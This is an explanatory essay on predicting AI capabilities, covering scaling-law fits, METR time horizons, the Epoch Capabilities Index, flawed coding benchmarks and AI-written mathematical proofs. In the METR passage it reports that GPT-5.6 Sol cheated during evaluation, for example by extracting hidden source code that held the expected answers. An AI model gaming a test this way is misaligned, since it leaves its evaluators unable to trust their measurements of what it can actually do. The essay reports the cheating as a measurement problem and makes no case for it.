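A team that can build small versions of its recipe can measure them and work out how the results change with size, so it doesn't have to argue from brains. Developers of language models do this routinely. Before they pay for a large training run, they can estimate quite accurately how well the finished model will predict text. Predicting what else the model will be able to do is much harder.

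### Predicting a training run from smaller ones

In pre-training, a language model guesses each next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Its loss measures how badly it guesses. The loss on a token is the natural logarithm of one over the probability the model gave that token before seeing it. If that probability was one in seven, the loss is ln 7, or about 1.95. Developers average the loss over many tokens of text.

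Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion weights. They then fitted a formula to the final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know exactly what a writer will say next. The second and third terms are the extra loss from limited network size and limited training text, and the exponents α and β set how quickly these terms shrink as N and D grow. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

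Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a team with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger network and more text. DeepMind's model Gopher had 280 billion weights and learned from 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that a model a quarter of that size, with over four times as much text, would do better for about the same cost. They trained one, Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla the formula gives

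L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

It gives 1.99 for Gopher. Chinchilla did predict text better than Gopher on every part of a large standard collection, so the small models had correctly shown which of the two much larger models would do better.

A trend can look very regular and still mislead people because of a detail in the experiments behind it. In an earlier scaling law, published in 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the network 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about 3.2 times. They attributed part of the disagreement to a setting that Kaplan's team had kept the same for training runs of every length, which made training on less text look less effective than it was. Meanwhile, developers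 had been building ever larger models and training most of them on about 300 billion tokens.

The newer formula also had a fault. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published graph and refitted the formula, getting E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the constants had made the fit worse. With the corrected constants, Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.97 instead of 1.94.

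That difference is small for existing models, but it matters more further from the data. For a model with a trillion weights and 20 trillion training tokens, which takes about 200 times as much computation as Chinchilla, the original formula predicts a loss of 1.80 and the corrected one predicts 1.88. The corrected formula also implies that no model can get below 1.82, so it rules out the loss that the original predicts.

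*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tests the formula by fitting it to smaller runs and predicting larger ones. The formula fits the whole set of runs well, but its predictions get worse as the gap in computing power between the fitted and predicted runs widens. Its optimal split of a computing budget between weights and training tokens is less sensitive to scale. According to the derivation in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), the best number of tokens per weight is proportional to C^((α−β)/(α+β)), where C is the computing budget. Since α and β are nearly equal, a thousandfold larger budget changes this ratio by only about 16% with the corrected constants.

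### From guessing text to doing tasks

A loss of 1.94 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14%. This number doesn't show whether the model can repair a program or plan an experiment. A model can lower its loss by learning more surnames, learning to reason, or both.

A model can predict text better than another and still do worse in some subjects. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher and scored higher on MMLU, a test with exam questions in 57 subjects, by 67.6% to 60.0%. It did better in 51 subjects but worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. A group of 73 experienced forecasters had expected the best model to score 63.4% on MMLU by June 2023, and Chinchilla passed that more than a year early.

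Developers try to predict a large model's test scores in two steps. They predict the model's loss, then use smaller models to estimate what score goes with that loss. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had used much smaller runs to predict GPT-4's loss and its success rate on a set of programming problems. In the same report, OpenAI warned that some abilities were still hard to predict. On one test of judgment, larger models had been scoring worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

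Researchers disagree about how often abilities appear suddenly. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues listed many that seemed absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, such as adding three-digit numbers. The next year, Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues argued that the scoring had produced most of these jumps. Suppose an answer has ten digits and counts as correct only if every digit is right:

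| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The model improves steadily from row to row, but someone who sees only the right-hand column will think it suddenly learned arithmetic. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave credit for nearly correct answers, the improvement looked smooth.

This explains many of the jumps, but they still matter. Someone who needs the sum needs every digit to be right, and a program that rewrites itself may stop working because of one bad line. The explanation also means that a developer could predict some jumps by measuring the chance of getting each digit right in small models and extrapolating from that. It is obvious what to measure for long addition, but nobody knows which steadily improving quantity would show that a model is about to become able to design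 a better training program.

Even ordinary test scores often fail to follow a simple curve. In 2025, Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho re-examined published results and found that scores followed a regular scaling law in only 39% of cases. They also found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. An extrapolation is therefore most believable when scores on the same task have already risen smoothly over several model sizes. The loss formula also describes only pre-training, and developers now get much of a model's ability from the reinforcement learning that follows.

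### Measuring ability in hours

METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, leaves out loss and measures what AIs can do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, collected 170 tasks, most of them in software, and timed skilled people on nearly all of them. The easiest took a few seconds, such as picking out a script from four file names. One of the eight-hour tasks was to make a financial program run thirty times faster. Each AI then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its results:

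P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, while h and β differ between AIs. When t equals h, the AI succeeds half the time, so h is its 50% time horizon. β sets how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. An AI with a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.86 would succeed on 80% of 24-minute tasks and 20% of ten-hour tasks.

The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and AIs usually finish them several times faster than people do. An AI's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about two and a quarter hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

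GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. METR's later estimates are much longer, but also much less certain:

| AI | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 (April 2025) | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
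| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |

Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that continued, then between mid-2028 and mid-2031 it would reach tasks that take a person a month. So far, forecasts from this trend have been too low. Projecting from o3's horizon at that rate gives about five hours for February 2026, but Opus 4.6 reached about twelve, roughly nine months ahead of the trend. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR calculated a worst case for OpenAI's models of 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. Opus 4.6, a competitor's model, nearly reached that figure two months earlier.

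In January 2026, Cotra, who forecast AI from biological anchors in 2020, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year. The next month, after seeing the result for Opus 4.6, she wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecast was much too conservative and that she now expected more than 100 hours.

Another forecast, for tasks that models can do without writing out any reasoning first, failed even faster. Using data up to April 2026, researchers estimated that the time horizon for such tasks could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is probably already at 15 to 40 minutes.

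The recipe changed a great deal along the trend. GPT-2 only continued pieces of text, while later systems were trained with reinforcement learning, reason in writing before they act, and use scaffolds that let them run programs. *METR Time Horizons* puts growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold since, and links the speedup to reinforcement learning. The trend therefore describes an industry that kept finding better recipes and spending more on them. This is a reason to expect that developers will reach longer horizons somehow, but it is much weaker evidence that a present recipe will reach them if scaled up.

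The unit of measurement is also less reliable than it looks. In one of Kwa and colleagues' checks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix a problem as the code's maintainers did. METR (2026) later enlarged its set to 228 tasks, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because the tasks were different. Of the 31 tasks that should take people eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest.

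Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that multiplying the time a task takes people by the same factor can raise its difficulty for AIs by different amounts. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are only slightly harder for AIs than tasks that take 2 minutes, but difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

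METR's (2026) analysis of the curve-fitting found that if Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9. Its occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, which raised its estimated success rate on long tasks. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein on the Opus 4.6 figure: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

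By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In its June evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) estimated the model's horizon at 11.3 hours if these attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. It did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's table still had no horizons for newer leading models as of October.

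Task length may stop being a useful concept beyond a few days. All of METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months involves other people, and METR (2026) calls speculation about such long horizons fraught. Cotra pointed out that a test with a hundred easy questions is a hundred short tasks, and that many year-long software projects may be similar. If so, AIs that reliably completed 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any size, with some of them dividing up the work for others. That would answer the ladder question, since one more step in ability would be enough to make all longer projects possible. Cotra doubted that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

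### One scale for many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers a wider range of abilities. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into one score for each model. It assumes that a model's expected result on a test depends on the model's index C, the test's difficulty d and a slope a:

expected result = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − d))).

Suppose a test has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. A model with an index of 130 should get 12%, one with 150 should get 50%, and one with 174 should get 92%. Another 14 index points would raise the score by only 6 percentage points, so this test would be of little use for measuring further progress. A harder test would measure it better, and Epoch can put the two tests on the same scale using results from models that have taken both. It can therefore compare models released years apart even if no single test suits both of them.

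The newsletter *The Epoch Brief* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the index, five points above the previous best. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and extending that trend would have given too low a forecast, as with time horizons. The index also tracks the best model from any company, so the recipe behind the top score has changed just as much.

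Extending the line gives a predicted top score of about 188 by late 2027, but that number has no meaning outside the tests. Nguyen and Fithian note that a time horizon is tied to something familiar, while the index lacks that connection so that it can include many more kinds of test. Epoch can translate an index score into expected results on existing tests, but no point on the scale marks the ability to improve an AI without help. A single number also leaves out the uneven profile that Hendrycks and colleagues wanted developers to report in full.

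### When the machine has already done it

The best evidence that a recipe reaches a level of intelligence is a machine built with that recipe that performs at that level. Such a machine settles every part of the claim that the level is achievable, except whether people can recognise what they have built.

Programming tests show how easily this can go wrong. SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test that the Darwin Gödel Machine used, has 500 problems. An AI solves one if its repair passes a set of hidden checks. By early 2026, the best models were scoring about 81%, and progress had slowed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped using it.

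OpenAI's engineers examined 138 problems that one of its models did not consistently solve, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, and in one case a correct repair failed unless the AI happened to name a new function "get_annotation". If the roughly 82 faulty problems were impossible, a perfect programmer would have scored at most about 84% on the full test.

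All the leading models that OpenAI tested had also seen at least some of the problems or solutions in training. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of one problem's description and repair word for word when given only the problem's identification number. These leaks raised scores and unfair checks lowered them, so nobody could say how far a score of 81% was from a model's real ability. This is less of a problem for the Darwin Gödel Machine's results, because the same language model made every version's repairs and had the same chance to remember the answers.

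OpenAI recommended a harder test, SWE-bench Pro, and the best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken too, and withdraws the recommendation. If only 70% of the tasks were sound, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the total. Some checks were loose enough to accept incomplete repairs.

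Good checks may still cover only a narrow kind of work. METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, and Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR notes that earlier AIs could solve many hour-long programming problems but made catastrophic mistakes when asked to stock a vending machine or organise a simple party. People who can solve those programming problems can nearly always do these everyday tasks too, so a test designed for people may be a poor guide to an AI's other abilities.

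The mathematical results of 2026 avoid most of these problems. In November, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described on his blog, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. This algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem had been open since the late 1970s. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, appeared the same month. Nobody could have leaked the answers, because the problems were unsolved. Both proofs of VP ≠ VNP also came in versions for Lean, a program that checks every step, so verifying them doesn't depend on the AI's confidence or a reader's patience.

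A proof shows that an AI can solve a problem, but not how often it solves problems like it. In October, OpenAI published solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that the company's model had tried about 4,000, so it made publishable progress on roughly one in eleven. That rate is excellent for mathematics, where a checker can discard the failures, but it would be much less useful in work where nobody can tell the failures from the successes.

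Judging research is work of that kind. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) tested whether AIs could tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. Some proposals are far more valuable than others, and Anthropic points out that a bad choice at the start can waste a lot of time. The researchers discussed their disagreements before giving final scores, and the test kept only the pairs they felt strongly about. That left 92 pairs, on which an experienced researcher would agree with the chosen answer an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, two scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below 50%.

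With only 92 pairs, coin tosses would match Fable 5's score about 4% of the time, so small differences between models mean little. The test also measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which proposals are better. Even so, models that can settle famous conjectures should have come closer to the human score if their ability were general. Their weakness may lie in judging without feedback rather than in research as a whole. In Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than human experts when it could see the results. A self-improving AI would get such feedback on changes it can test in an afternoon, but it would have to choose among year-long research programmes without such feedback, much as the models in TASTE did.
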